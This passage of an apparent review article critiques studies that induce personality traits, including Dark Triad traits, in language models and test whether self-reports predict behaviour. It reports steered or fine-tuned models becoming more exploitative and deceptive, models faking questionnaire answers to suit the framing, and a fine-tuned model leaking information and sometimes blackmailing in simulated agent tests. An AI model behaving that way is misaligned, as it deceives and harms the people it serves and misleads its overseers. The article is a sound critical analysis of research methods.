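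At strength 0.4, four of the 12 scenarios accounted for about three quarters of the increase. The model became more willing to report a colleague's error for its own advantage (from 2.0 to 4.0), claim credit for a team's work (2.0 to 4.0), let a useful misunderstanding continue (2.0 to 3.6) and retaliate after a public insult (2.0 to 3.4). Scores stayed at 1.0 in the two deception scenarios, which were about letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a defect from a car buyer. In the message game, the model's answers were the same in every condition.

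In Berg and Lulla's study, steering changed the scenario scores by 0.77 points on a five-point scale, and the steered model still scored below the midpoint. They report this change as 10.62 standard deviations, which would be an enormous effect in psychology. The figure is so large because the standard deviation comes from five nearly identical runs of one model, whereas in psychology it usually comes from differences between people.

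Berg and Lulla say that cognitive empathy remained mostly intact when it fell from 3.92 to 3.50, but the same calculation puts that drop at about 10 standard deviations by their own measure. Callousness changed much more in raw points, from 1.77 to 3.73, so the steered model resembles the human pattern to some degree.

In the dilemmas, the model's endorsement of harm rose when Berg and Lulla amplified the dark features, when they suppressed those features, and when they amplified the features found by label. They conclude that the features found by label change only what the model reports about itself, but amplifying them more than doubled its endorsement of harm. Perhaps any strong enough disturbance makes this model more accepting of harm. Steering with random features would test that.

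### Separate circuits or a weak test of lying

Berg and Lulla infer that exploitation and deception rely on separable pathways in the model. They suggest that safety training may have protected honesty more strongly than it protected against exploitation. The three features also had different effects. The manipulation feature, for example, made the model more exploitative but not more aggressive, while the feature for acting without consequences made it more aggressive and more callous. Together, the three features raised the scenario score by 0.77, less than the 0.85 sum of their separate increases, so Berg and Lulla are mistaken in saying that the combined effect was larger than the sum.

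The message game can't support the inference about deception. The model sent the same message when Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs of the two options, so it was apparently ignoring who stood to gain. Its answers didn't change even under the Machiavellian prompt, which pushed the scenario score almost to its maximum. Since the game didn't detect dishonesty in a model told to manipulate people, its failure to detect dishonesty in a steered model isn't evidence that the steered model is honest.

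The two deception scenarios are better evidence because their scores can change. Under the Machiavellian prompt, the 12 scenarios averaged 4.83, or 58 points out of 60, so neither deception scenario can have scored below 3. But there are only two, and both started at the lowest possible score, while the four scenarios that rose most started at 2. Steering can raise a scenario from the lowest score, as one feature did for a scenario about ignoring bullying. Still, making the model cheat a car buyer may take stronger steering than making it take credit for a team's work.

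The distinction between the categories is also doubtful. Letting someone stay mistaken because it benefits you is deceptive, and claiming sole credit for shared work usually involves a lie. In the dilemmas, steering also led the model to endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. So the steered model became more willing to deceive in some situations, and the null result covers only two serious kinds of deception.

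Even a perfect measure would show the separation in only one direction. If exploitation rises and lying doesn't, lying might use the same pathway but need stronger steering. Finding an intervention that increases lying without increasing exploitation would rule this out. Domingues and colleagues provide something close to it. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before training and $r'$ the rate afterwards, their measure of change is

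$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. In Gemma 4 31B, deception had an average change of 0.425, while no other behaviour exceeded 0.066. Because the models' deception rates started between 46% and 70%, a change of 0.425 corresponds to an increase of only 13 to 23 percentage points.

This suggests that deception can change separately from other bad behaviour, as Berg and Lulla propose. But it counts against their explanation that safety training made the model's honesty especially hard to change, because deception increased more than any of the other seven behaviours (0.446) in Llama 3.3 70B, the model they steered. The models fine-tuned on Dark Triad questionnaires also lied more on average.

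### A disposition or a role

The three features come from a comparison between two characters the model was playing, one of whom was described in the prompt as "willing to exploit and deceive without remorse". The features may therefore represent playing a villain, and amplifying them may make the model play that role without changing any lasting disposition. The tests would encourage this, because each began with instructions that the model was taking a personality questionnaire and had to answer with a single digit.

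Models' Dark Triad scores shift to suit the situation described in the prompt. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, tested seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, with framings such as a psychological assessment for a job or for a court. Most models lowered their scores when a good impression would help them and raised them when a bad impression would. Job settings generally produced larger changes than legal ones.

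The role explanation doesn't easily account for the deception scenarios, where the model prompted to play a Machiavellian gave dark answers and the steered model didn't. Steering therefore didn't induce the whole role, but the prompt was also much stronger. A fairer comparison would use a mild persona, such as "slightly Machiavellian", adjusted until its average scenario score matched the steered model's 2.15. If this persona raised scores on the same scenarios as steering and left the two deception scenarios at 1.0, a weak villain role would explain all of steering's effects. If it raised the deception scores too, steering the features would have to be doing something else.

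Whether an agent is playing a villain or has a lasting disposition to harm matters less for safety than for predicting its behavior. An agent with access to someone's email can do as much damage in either case, but a role may disappear when the prompt no longer resembles a personality test.

### From scenarios to longer tasks

There is little evidence on whether a single agent with Dark Triad traits breaks rules during a task with many steps. Most of the evidence comes from vignettes and short games. In the fine-tuning study, human participants inflated balloons for money, gambled, and competed for control of hidden resources. These were the study's closest games to a longer task, but Lulla and colleagues didn't give them to the models because each move depends on feedback from the last. Models can play some games of this kind, since GPT-4.1 played Dubedy's slot machine for up to 50 rounds.

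Text adventure games provide one longer test, although the agent wasn't a language model with a persona. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Dynamics*, trained a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from points which actions to take. A separate classifier judged whether each possible action was high, neutral or low in a trait, and the agent adjusted its estimate of the action's value accordingly:

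$$Q' = Q + \gamma C$$

Here $Q$ is the value learned from points, $C$ is 1, 0 or −1, and $\gamma$ sets the strength and direction of the trait. Some games require a violent act, such as killing a troll to get past it. In these situations, the agent high in psychopathy assigned psychopathic actions a probability of 25.5%, compared with 1.4% for the agent low in psychopathy.

Over whole games, however, the agent high in psychopathy was the only one of the 16 personalities whose actions didn't shift in the intended direction. Killing the troll isn't rule-breaking, since the game can't continue without it. Rewarding an agent for actions that a classifier has labeled psychopathic also amounts to a very direct instruction to take them.

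Better tests already exist. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of tool use that contained no Dark Triad material, then placed it in simulated situations where it could leak information or blackmail someone. Leaking rose from 4.6% to about 24%, blackmail stayed below 3%, and separate tests found no scheming. Removing the harmful actions from the training records made no meaningful difference. Lulla and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, and Berg and Lulla steered it. Testing their versions in these situations, or in the simulated jobs that Chen and colleagues used to test ordinary personas, would show whether models that give darker answers also take more harmful actions.

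## When questionnaire answers change and behaviour does not

Models pushed toward Dark Triad traits gave darker questionnaire answers and often made darker choices too. With ordinary traits, the answers can change without a matching change in behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion* (NeurIPS workshop 2025; ICML 2026 poster), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues compared what models report about themselves with what they do, and concluded that personas mostly change the reports. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, qualified this conclusion in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, which examined when self-reports do predict behaviour.

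### Two questionnaires and four tasks

Han and colleagues tested 12 instruction-tuned models. Six were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the others were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model answered a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. It answered every item 27 times, three times with each combination of three sampling temperatures (which set how random the output is) and three nearly empty system prompts.

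The models then did four tasks adapted from psychology:

- **Risk.** In the Columbia Card Task, the model decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, while a bad card costs points and ends the game.
- **Implicit bias.** The model assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups, for example Black or White.
- **Calibration.** The model answers a factual question, rates its confidence, then sees its answer again and gives a second rating. This task yields two measures: whether confidence matches accuracy, and whether the two ratings match each other.
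- **Conformity.** The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma. It then sees the same dilemma with a user arguing for the opposite answer, and the researchers record whether it switches.

For most pairs of trait and measure, research on people suggests whether the measure should rise or fall with the trait. For example, agreeable people tend to conform more, and people with strong self-regulation tend to take fewer risks.

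### Slightly better than a coin toss

About 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Han and colleagues also counted how often each model's associations had the expected sign, whether or not they were significant. The share was between 43% and 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68% for GPT-4o. Qwen3 235B reached 82% and was the only model whose confidence interval excluded 50%. With 12 models, one such result could occur by chance. The count also ignores the strength of the associations, so a model can get most signs right even if its associations are too weak to be useful.

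If self-reports and behaviour were unrelated, only about 5% of the associations should be significant. Taken at face value, the 24% that were significant suggest that the models' answers were related to their behaviour, but the relationship was as likely to be the reverse of the human one as to match it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a human-like link than against any link at all.

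The comparison with people is also uneven. Human studies compare different people, whereas Han and colleagues mostly compared runs of the same model that differed only in temperature, system prompt and random seed. This is closer to giving one person the same questionnaire 27 times and checking whether small changes in the answers predict small changes in how that person gambles. Han and colleagues also estimate that instruction training made Big Five answers about 40% less variable than those of base models. This further limits what the answers can predict, because even a real trait can't predict much if it hardly varies.

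### A persona that showed in the answers

Inducing a trait avoids this problem because it creates a larger difference. Han and colleagues tested two personas, one agreeable ("You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate") and one self-regulated, described with words such as "disciplined", "goal-oriented" and "focused". They used three prompt formats and three sets of adjectives for each, so the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. None of the adjectives refers to gambling or changing one's mind, though "agreeable" hints at agreeing with the user.

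They then asked how well each measure could tell a run with the persona from one without it, using logistic regression:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{persona})}{1 - P(\text{persona})} = \beta_0 + \beta x + \text{controls}$$

Here $x$ is the measure in standard deviations. A $\beta$ of 0 means the measure contains no information about whether the persona was present.

| Persona | Measure | β across the three prompt formats |
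|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | Conformity | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated | Cards turned over | −0.14 to 0.20 |

An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the agreeable persona was present by between 37 and 81, while the same increase in conformity multiplied them by at most 1.4. The persona had some effect on conformity, but the results ranged from non-significant to highly significant depending on the prompt format. It had no significant effect on risk-taking.

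These results show that a large change in self-report can come with little or no average change in a related behaviour. Han and colleagues make the stronger claim that personas steer only "surface-level self-reports". That doesn't fit the experiments in which agreeable personas changed cooperation and openness changed the prices of lotteries. The claim is also hard to support with this design, which could have missed real effects in several ways.

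### How the design could hide an effect

Han and colleagues tested each persona on a single behaviour, and neither was an ideal choice. The card prompt tells the model to maximise its points, which a goal-oriented character should try to do. If $m$ good cards and one bad card remain, each good card earns $g$ points and the bad one costs $L$, then turning one more card gains on average

$$\frac{m g - L}{m + 1}$$

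If turning the bad card loses 250 points, the best plan is to turn six cards when good cards earn 10 points each and 23 when they earn 30. A disciplined player would turn few cards in one version and many in the other, and might average the same number as a careless player who always turns 15. Measuring how far players are from the best number would test self-regulation better than counting the cards they turn. The task is a doubtful measure of a risk trait even in people. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) cites a large study in which behavioural risk tasks correlated only weakly with each other and with self-report.

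Models may already have conformed too often in the conformity task for an agreeable persona to raise the rate much. When Kocielnik and colleagues later ran a similar task without a persona, several models, including Qwen3 235B, switched to the user's answer 75% to 100% of the time. A disagreeable persona could have lowered the rate, as it lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but Han and colleagues didn't test one.

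Pooling the models could cancel out opposite effects. The regressions adjusted for each model's average but estimated one common slope for all 12. If the persona raised switching from 20% to 40% in half the models and lowered it from 60% to 40% in the other half, the average would stay at 40% even though every model had changed. Something similar happened in Han and colleagues' runs without personas. More agreeable self-reports were associated with more conformity in the large models (a coefficient of 6.61) and less in the small ones (−10.46). Both coefficients were significant, but the pooled coefficient of 0.91 was not.

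Predicting the persona from the behaviour would detect a simple shift in the average about as well as predicting the behaviour from the persona. But it doesn't report the change in usable units, such as cards turned or answers switched, and it can miss a change in spread. If a persona made the model turn exactly 16 cards every time, where before it had varied around 16, the slope would be zero even though the behaviour had clearly changed. The comparison was also uneven, because the self-report regressions used six trait scores at once and the behavioural ones used a single number.

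Finally, Han and colleagues left out reasoning models, and the card prompt allowed only a number as the answer. A model that can think first might work out what a disciplined person would do and then do it. The study could therefore have missed an effect of personas on newer systems, although later evidence suggests that reasoning alone doesn't remove the gap.

### Asking about the planned action

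Kocielnik and colleagues attributed the mismatch between answers and behaviour to the questionnaire rather than the models. Big Five items deliberately leave out the situation, so they predict any single act poorly, in people as well. The theory of planned behaviour, from social psychology, is much more specific. It holds that a person's intention to do something depends on their attitude toward doing it, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have, and that this intention predicts the act.

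Its questions specify the target, action, context and time. A Big Five item might ask whether the model sees itself as cautious, while the equivalent here is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully." The second item predicts behaviour in the card game better for the same reason that "Will you vote on Thursday?" predicts turnout better than "Are you a responsible person?" A careful person may have a good reason to gamble in one game, and their answer to the specific question can reflect that reason.

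The study tested 11 models on the same four kinds of task, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and four that Han and colleagues had also tested. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers about the planned action correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk, conformity and calibration. Correlations for Big Five traits reached at most 0.07 on the same tasks. Only 3 of the 88 Big Five correlations were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected. For Qwen3 235B, the exception in the first study, the average correlation was about 0.08 for Big Five traits and 0.72 for the planned-behaviour questions.

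This comparison favoured the specific questions in one respect, because Kocielnik and colleagues asked about two opposing policies for each task, such as relying on one's own judgement and deferring when uncertain. Each model supplied about 54 observations, half for each policy, and the correlation measured whether its behaviour fitted the policies it endorsed more strongly. A model that endorses independence and never defers can get a high correlation even if its 54 observations amount to little more than two distinct cases. Big Five scores contain no such contrast, so they had to predict differences that came mainly from temperature, seed and system prompt.

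Unreliable answers may also have weakened the Big Five results. The models had no personas in the main comparison, and the average reliability was lower for every trait than it was with personas. It fell to 0.24 for extraversion, partly because GPT-4o mini answered erratically. Kocielnik and colleagues reject unreliability as an explanation because the items for each trait agreed with one another about as well as they do in people, but that was true when the models had personas.

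### Removing the questionnaire from the conversation

Unlike most broad trait questions, a question about a planned action also names the action. If the questionnaire and the task are in the same conversation, the model has its earlier answer in context when it chooses, and the question may work as a mild instruction. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by putting the two in separate conversations.

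| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Conformity | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk | 0.22 | 0.12 | no clear change |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

The link for conformity disappeared because the models' behaviour changed, while their questionnaire answers stayed fairly similar. After answering questions about independent judgement, models almost never gave in to the user, with no switching in 99.7% of observations. In a fresh conversation, some of the same models switched nearly every time.

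A few questions in the context can almost eliminate conformity in these models, so the agreeable persona's small effect on it doesn't mean that the behaviour is fixed. The text that reduced conformity described the behaviour itself.

For calibration, the link between questionnaire answers and behaviour mostly held across conversations. For implicit bias, the link was stable but negative, so when a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, it tended to produce more of them. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training shapes what models say about bias more than the associations they have learned. Results on the word-sorting task hardly changed between conversations, with a correlation of 0.98, so the task seems to measure something that neither questions nor personas easily affect.

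Only two of the 11 models kept a positive link overall in separate conversations. The link fell from 0.75 to 0.65 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and rose from 0.38 to 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B. For Qwen3 235B, it fell from 0.72 to −0.14. A company that asked Qwen about its intentions and then deployed it in new conversations would have been badly misled.

Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 character descriptions that varied in occupation, background and personality. These made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but no model that had lacked a link between its self-reports and its behaviour gained one. The result supports the first study's warning that a persona can stabilise answers without aligning behaviour with them. But it isn't a second test of trait induction, because the characters weren't designed to differ in conformity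 or caution.

Another possible remedy is to ask about things that models do instead of borrowing questions from human psychology. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 such items, on behaviours such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers. The 25 models answered consistently, and the items formed five reliable factors. But self-reports correlated at only 0.09 on average with human ratings of the models' open-ended responses. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.Ასking about things that models do is therefore not enough to make self-reports match behaviour. The planned-behaviour questions did better in the same conversation because they concerned the exact act that followed and the model had just read them.

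### Knowing and deciding

The card game and the word-sorting task came from research on people, but nobody had checked that these versions measured the intended traits. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) began *ActTraitBench* by checking this for their own tasks. They wrote short scenarios for narrow parts of the Big Five, such as trust or organisation, and gave them to up to 94 Chinese-speaking volunteers. They kept a scenario only if people's decisions correlated with their questionnaire scores, and rewrote or replaced the others. After three rounds, 11 tasks remained, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.54. Repeated selection probably inflates these correlations, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so the tasks still need to be tested on new participants.

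In each task, the model gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explains it in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 scores the number and the explanation together from 1 to 5, and a further step matches the scores to the human distribution. Human raters agreed closely with GPT-5.4 on 200 sampled responses. The score reflects the explanation as well as the choice, so a persona that affects only the wording could still raise it.

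The "knowledge–decision gap" is the average squared difference between a model's questionnaire score $K$ and its decision score $D$ over the five traits and three runs:

$$G = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{3} \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \left(K_i^{(m)} - D_i^{(m)}\right)^2$$

People had a gap of 0.445. Without personas, 11 of the 14 models had a larger gap, up to 2.170 for MiniMax M2.5. Qwen3 1.7B had the smallest gap, 0.189, but only because most of its scores on both sides were near the middle of the scale. A small gap can therefore mean either consistency or the lack of any distinct trait.

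Much of the gap in larger models comes from flattering self-reports. GLM-5 rated its own neuroticism at 1.08, almost the minimum, but its decisions scored 3.39. This trait accounts for about 60% of its total gap of 1.789. The conversion to the human distribution may also widen the gap, because it replaces each decision score with the average of a band of human scores. Averages are less extreme than individual scores, while questionnaire answers can reach the ends of the scale.

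Yang and colleagues then assigned personas with a target of 4 (high) or 2 (low) on each trait. In 12 of the 14 models, decisions were further from the target than questionnaire answers were. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the average distance was 0.545 for decisions and 0.121 for questionnaire answers. For GPT-4o, the two were nearly equal, at 0.494 and 0.477.

The same data suggest that personas did change behaviour. The table compares how far the models' decision scores were from the targets with and without a persona. The distance without a persona shows how far off the scores would have been if the persona had done nothing.

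| Model | High target, no persona | High target, persona | Low target, no persona | Low target, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.36 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.69 | 1.28 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.46 | 1.40 | 0.53 |

Low-trait personas brought decisions much closer to their targets in all four models. High-trait personas reduced the distance much less, except in GPT-4o. Some of their decisions may have overshot the target, which the distances don't show. Han and colleagues tested only high-trait personas, and might have found a larger effect on behaviour if they had also tested low-trait ones.

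In ActTraitBench, the gap also appears in models that reason before answering. The thinking version of Qwen3 235B had a gap of 1.541. When Yang and colleagues asked seven models to think step by step under a persona, the gap grew slightly, by 0.064 on average. A more directed prompt, which told the same models to state their traits, identify the ones relevant to the situation and plan an action consistent with them, reduced the gap by 0.416. Simply reminding the models of the persona reduced it by 0.330. So the models can act in character when told to connect the persona to the decision, but this change in behaviour followed an explicit request to be consistent.

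The size of this improvement is uncertain because Yang and colleagues compared single runs. DeepSeek V3.1's starting gap was 1.856 in this comparison but 0.749 in the main results. That difference is larger than the change the directed prompt produced in most models.

### Situational judgment tests

Situational judgment tests, which employers have long used, fall between a questionnaire and a task. They describe a realistic problem at work and ask the candidate to choose a response. *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses one to test models playing police officers. Experts wrote 20 scenarios, each with six reasonable responses, one for each HEXACO trait, and GPT-4.1 generated variations. The personas were fictional officers based on types such as the cooperative "Reciprocator" and the disengaged "Avoider". Most of the results come from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model.

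Scores from the scenarios predicted results on other tests better than scores from a HEXACO questionnaire did. Agreeableness in the scenarios correlated at 0.70 with EmoBench, a benchmark of emotional understanding, compared with 0.51 for agreeableness on the questionnaire. The scenarios and the questionnaire correlated with each other at only 0.25 to 0.35. EmoBench also consists of questions, so this shows only that answers to one set of questions predict answers to another.

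The forced-choice format also distorts the scores, because the model picks one of six responses and choosing the agreeable one more often must lower its score on another trait. Yost and colleagues found that agreeableness, openness, emotionality and honesty-humility were associated with better EmoBench scores and worse TruthfulQA scores, while conscientiousness and extraversion showed the reverse. Forced choice alone could produce part of that opposition. Because every response is acceptable, the test measures the model's priorities but can't detect a willingness to break rules.

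Its most useful result may be that the scenario explained 38.9% of the variation in responses, while the average effect of a persona explained 3.8%. The remaining 57.3% may come partly from personas responding differently to different scenarios, which an average would hide. A persona's effect in one scenario is therefore a poor guide to its effect in another, even when both are multiple-choice questions about police work.

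A model's behaviour can also change with its role. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compared nine models' behavioural profiles when they made decisions themselves, gave advice and carried out tasks. Profiles from different roles correlated at 0.76 on average, but the lowest correlation for a single model was 0.37. A situational judgment test mainly measures how a model behaves when it makes decisions itself. If a persona makes a model choose the cautious response on such a test, researchers still have to check whether it acts cautiously when carrying out the task.

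## Comparison with trait–behaviour correlations in people

A persona can affect a model's choices differently from how the same trait affects a person's. This matters to researchers who use models as stand-ins for people, for instance to predict how an agreeable customer would handle a dispute. They need to know how strongly traits predict people's behaviour, and whether induced traits affect models similarly.

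### How well traits predict generosity in people

In people, traits predict cooperation and generosity only weakly. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined results from decades of experiments with economic games and found overall correlations between traits and prosocial behaviour ranging from −0.18 to 0.26. The correlations for honesty-humility and agreeableness are therefore no higher than 0.26. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in behaviour. If trait and behaviour both follow a bell curve, then in a random pair of people, the one with more of the trait behaves more prosocially about 58% of the time.

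Thielmann and colleagues also propose that a trait should matter when the situation lets a person act on it, for example by exploiting someone or returning a favour. Most of the traits that predicted prosocial behaviour were conceptually linked to such opportunities, especially the opportunity to exploit. On this account, honesty-humility should affect a player's choices more when the player can safely take advantage of a partner. A model that became equally generous in every game would therefore differ from people, even if its average trait–behaviour correlation matched theirs.

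*Personality and prosocial behavior*, a separate meta-analysis with nearly the same title, covers 15 experiments and almost 2,500 observations. Agreeableness and openness predicted prosocial behaviour, but conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism did not. By contrast, steering Mistral-Nemo toward conscientiousness cut its typical rate of defection against a cooperative partner to zero, as did steering it toward agreeableness.

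### People and models in the same dispute

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* compares people and models more directly by putting them in the same situation. The human data come from KODIS, a collection of role-played disputes in which a buyer and seller argue over a refund, negative reviews and apologies after the sale of a basketball jersey for the buyer's sick nephew goes wrong. The researchers used 248 dialogues in which both people had Big Five scores. They simulated 500 dialogues with GPT-4o mini (labelled "GPT-4" in the paper) and 250 each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

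They drew the agents' trait levels from the distribution in the human sample and described each agent with graded adjectives like those in Serapio-García and colleagues' prompts, three per trait. For each outcome $y$, they fitted a regression on both parties' traits:

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} b_j\,\text{self}_j + \sum_{j=1}^{5} c_j\,\text{partner}_j + d\,\text{role}$$

The table lists the statistically significant effects of an agent's own traits. Points run from 0 to 100 and depend on how much each issue matters to the player. The other two rows are in log-odds, where −0.26 means the odds fall by about 23% per step of the trait.

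| Outcome | People | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | None | Agreeableness −4.38, extraversion +1.67 | Agreeableness −2.50 | Agreeableness −4.48, conscientiousness +1.72, openness +1.94 |
| Accepting an offer | Neuroticism −0.26 | None | Extraversion −0.17 | None |
| Staying instead of walking away | None | Openness −0.18 | Not reported | Neuroticism −0.18 |

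Agreeableness lowered the score of every model but had no detectable effect on people's scores. The human estimate, from 248 dialogues, was +0.69 points (p = 0.68), which implies a 95% confidence interval of about −2.6 to 4.0. That is precise enough to exclude the estimates for GPT-4o mini and Gemini, though the interval just includes Claude's. If a step of agreeableness means the same for people and models, its effect was more negative in at least two of the models than in people.

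Agreeableness lowered GPT-4o mini's score in both roles, with reported effects of −2.62 for buyers and −3.32 for sellers. The seller figure is probably wrong. The paper also reports a difference of −3.40 between the roles, which would make the seller effect −6.02. The average of −2.62 and −6.02 is −4.32, close to the overall effect of −4.38, while the two reported figures average −2.97.

The agreeable agents may have scored lower partly because the researchers gave the apology more weight in their scoring, to match the human data, in which agreeable people cared more about an apology. An agent with a higher weight on the apology loses more points when it doesn't get one, however well it bargains. But agreeable people had the same preference and their scores didn't fall, so the weighting alone is unlikely to explain the difference between people and models.

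### Who accepts and who walks away

Neurotic people were less likely to accept offers, and people with neurotic partners were more likely to (+0.27). These two coefficients measure almost the same thing, because when a dispute ends in a deal, one party has accepted the other's offer. The researchers suggest that neurotic people hesitate to commit and that their partners appease them. However, the coefficients show that neurotic people were more often the ones whose offer the other side accepted, not that they made fewer deals.

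The coefficients for staying in the negotiation are also mirror images. This suggests that the regression covered only disputes in which one party walked away, so it estimated which party left rather than how often talks collapsed. The regression doesn't measure personality mismatch, although the researchers conclude that GPT-4o mini and Gemini disengage when their personality doesn't match their partner's. For GPT-4o mini, it shows that when the two agents differed in openness, the more open one was more likely to leave and the less open one was more likely to stay.

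The lack of a significant effect on walking away in people is very weak evidence that their personalities didn't matter. The estimate for extraversion was 0.59, over three times the size of the models' significant effects, but its p-value was 0.147. People's personalities may have mattered as much as the models' did, or more, without the study being able to detect it.

Some patterns matched between people and language models. Agreeable buyers were less likely to be the one who accepted, both among people (−0.39) and with GPT-4o mini (−0.14). Extraverted people made more threats and appeals to rules, as did extraverted agents run on GPT-4o mini and Gemini. Agreeableness made GPT-4o mini and Claude less likely to answer a calm message with a threat or an appeal to rules, but no trait had a significant effect on this in people.

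The player's role often mattered more than personality. GPT-4o mini sellers scored about 34 points more than buyers, while human sellers scored about 6 points fewer. The models also offered concessions earlier than people did, possibly because their prompt told them to include at least one compromise whenever they rejected an offer.

### Turning a trait up and down

Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, report a much closer match with people. Their method adjusts a trait continuously while the model writes. It needs two prompts, one describing a person very high in the trait and one describing a person very low in it. Before each word-piece, the model evaluates the candidates under both prompts, and the method combines the results:

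$$P'(t) = \text{softmax}\big(P_A(t) + \lambda\,(P_A(t) - P_B(t))\big)$$

Here $P_A(t)$ and $P_B(t)$ measure how strongly the model favours candidate $t$ under the high and low prompts, $\lambda$ sets the level of the trait, and softmax converts the combined values into probabilities. Suppose the model is about to write either "50" or "10". The high prompt gives these candidates values of 2 and 1, and the low prompt gives them 1 and 2. At $\lambda = 0$ only the high prompt counts, and the model writes "50" 73% of the time. This falls to 27% at $\lambda = -1$, where only the low prompt counts. At $\lambda = 10$ the combined values are 12 and −9, so the model almost always writes "50".

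The model played a dictator game in which it divided $100 with a coworker. Yeh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to seven values from −30 to 30 and shuffled the sentences in each description to create some variation.

| HEXACO trait | Correlation between $\lambda$ and the amount given |
|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.74 |
| Agreeableness | 0.49 |
| Emotionality | −0.03 |

The three traits rank in the same order as in people, where honesty-humility is the best predictor of giving, agreeableness comes second and emotionality has little effect. A random ordering of three traits would match one time in six. The description of high honesty-humility also includes the sentence "You never take advantage of others for their personal gain", which is close to a rule for dividing the money.

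### Why 0.74 is not a stronger version of 0.26

A correlation depends on how much the trait varies in the sample as well as on how much it affects behaviour. Suppose behaviour changes by $b$ for each unit of the trait, the trait has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and everything else that affects behaviour has a standard deviation of $s$. Then

$$r = \frac{b\sigma}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma^2 + s^2}}$$

If the slope is 0.2 and the residual standard deviation is 0.98, a trait with a standard deviation of 1 has a correlation of 0.20 with behaviour, which is within the range that Thielmann and colleagues found in people. Raising the trait's standard deviation to 3 increases the correlation to 0.52, although each unit of the trait has the same effect as before.

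People in a study bring their existing personalities, and most are near the middle. Yeh and colleagues instead chose an extreme range. Only values of $\lambda$ between −1 and 0 give a personality between the two written characters. Of the seven values they tested, 0 reproduces the high character, and the other six exaggerate one character or the other far beyond its description. In other experiments they used values from −10 to 2, a range in which they had consistently seen behaviour change smoothly.

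The residual spread differs too, because people bring different incomes, moods and ideas about what the game is for, while one model given the same sentences in a different order has far fewer sources of variation. The table shows how both differences affect the correlation when the slope stays at 0.2.

| Standard deviation of the trait | Residual spread 0.98 | Residual spread 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
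| 1 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.77 |

Even a correlation above 0.74 therefore doesn't show whether a trait affects the model more than, less than, or as much as it affects people.

This problem could also affect the ranking of the traits. Moving $\lambda$ from −30 to 30 may change honesty-humility more than agreeableness if the two honesty-humility prompts differ more than the two agreeableness prompts do. Honesty-humility would then have the higher correlation even if both traits had the same effect per unit.

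A fairer comparison would use slopes in shared units, such as extra dollars given per human standard deviation of honesty-humility. Researchers could give the model a questionnaire at each value of $\lambda$, convert its scores to human standard deviations and relate them to the amounts it gives. The dispute study comes closer to this because it matched the models' trait levels to the human distribution and reported slopes.

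### Traits that come in the wrong combinations

In people, traits tend to be correlated. Someone who is more agreeable than average may also be more honest or less anxious, and those traits contribute to the correlation between agreeableness and behaviour. A persona would need to shift those other traits by the same amounts to have the same overall effect. In an invented example, each standard deviation of agreeableness adds $2 to a gift and each standard deviation of honesty-humility adds $3. If people who are one standard deviation more agreeable are also 0.3 standard deviations higher in honesty-humility, they give $2.90 more. A persona that raises agreeableness by one standard deviation adds $5 if it also raises honesty-humility by one standard deviation, but only $0.50 if it lowers honesty-humility by half a standard deviation.

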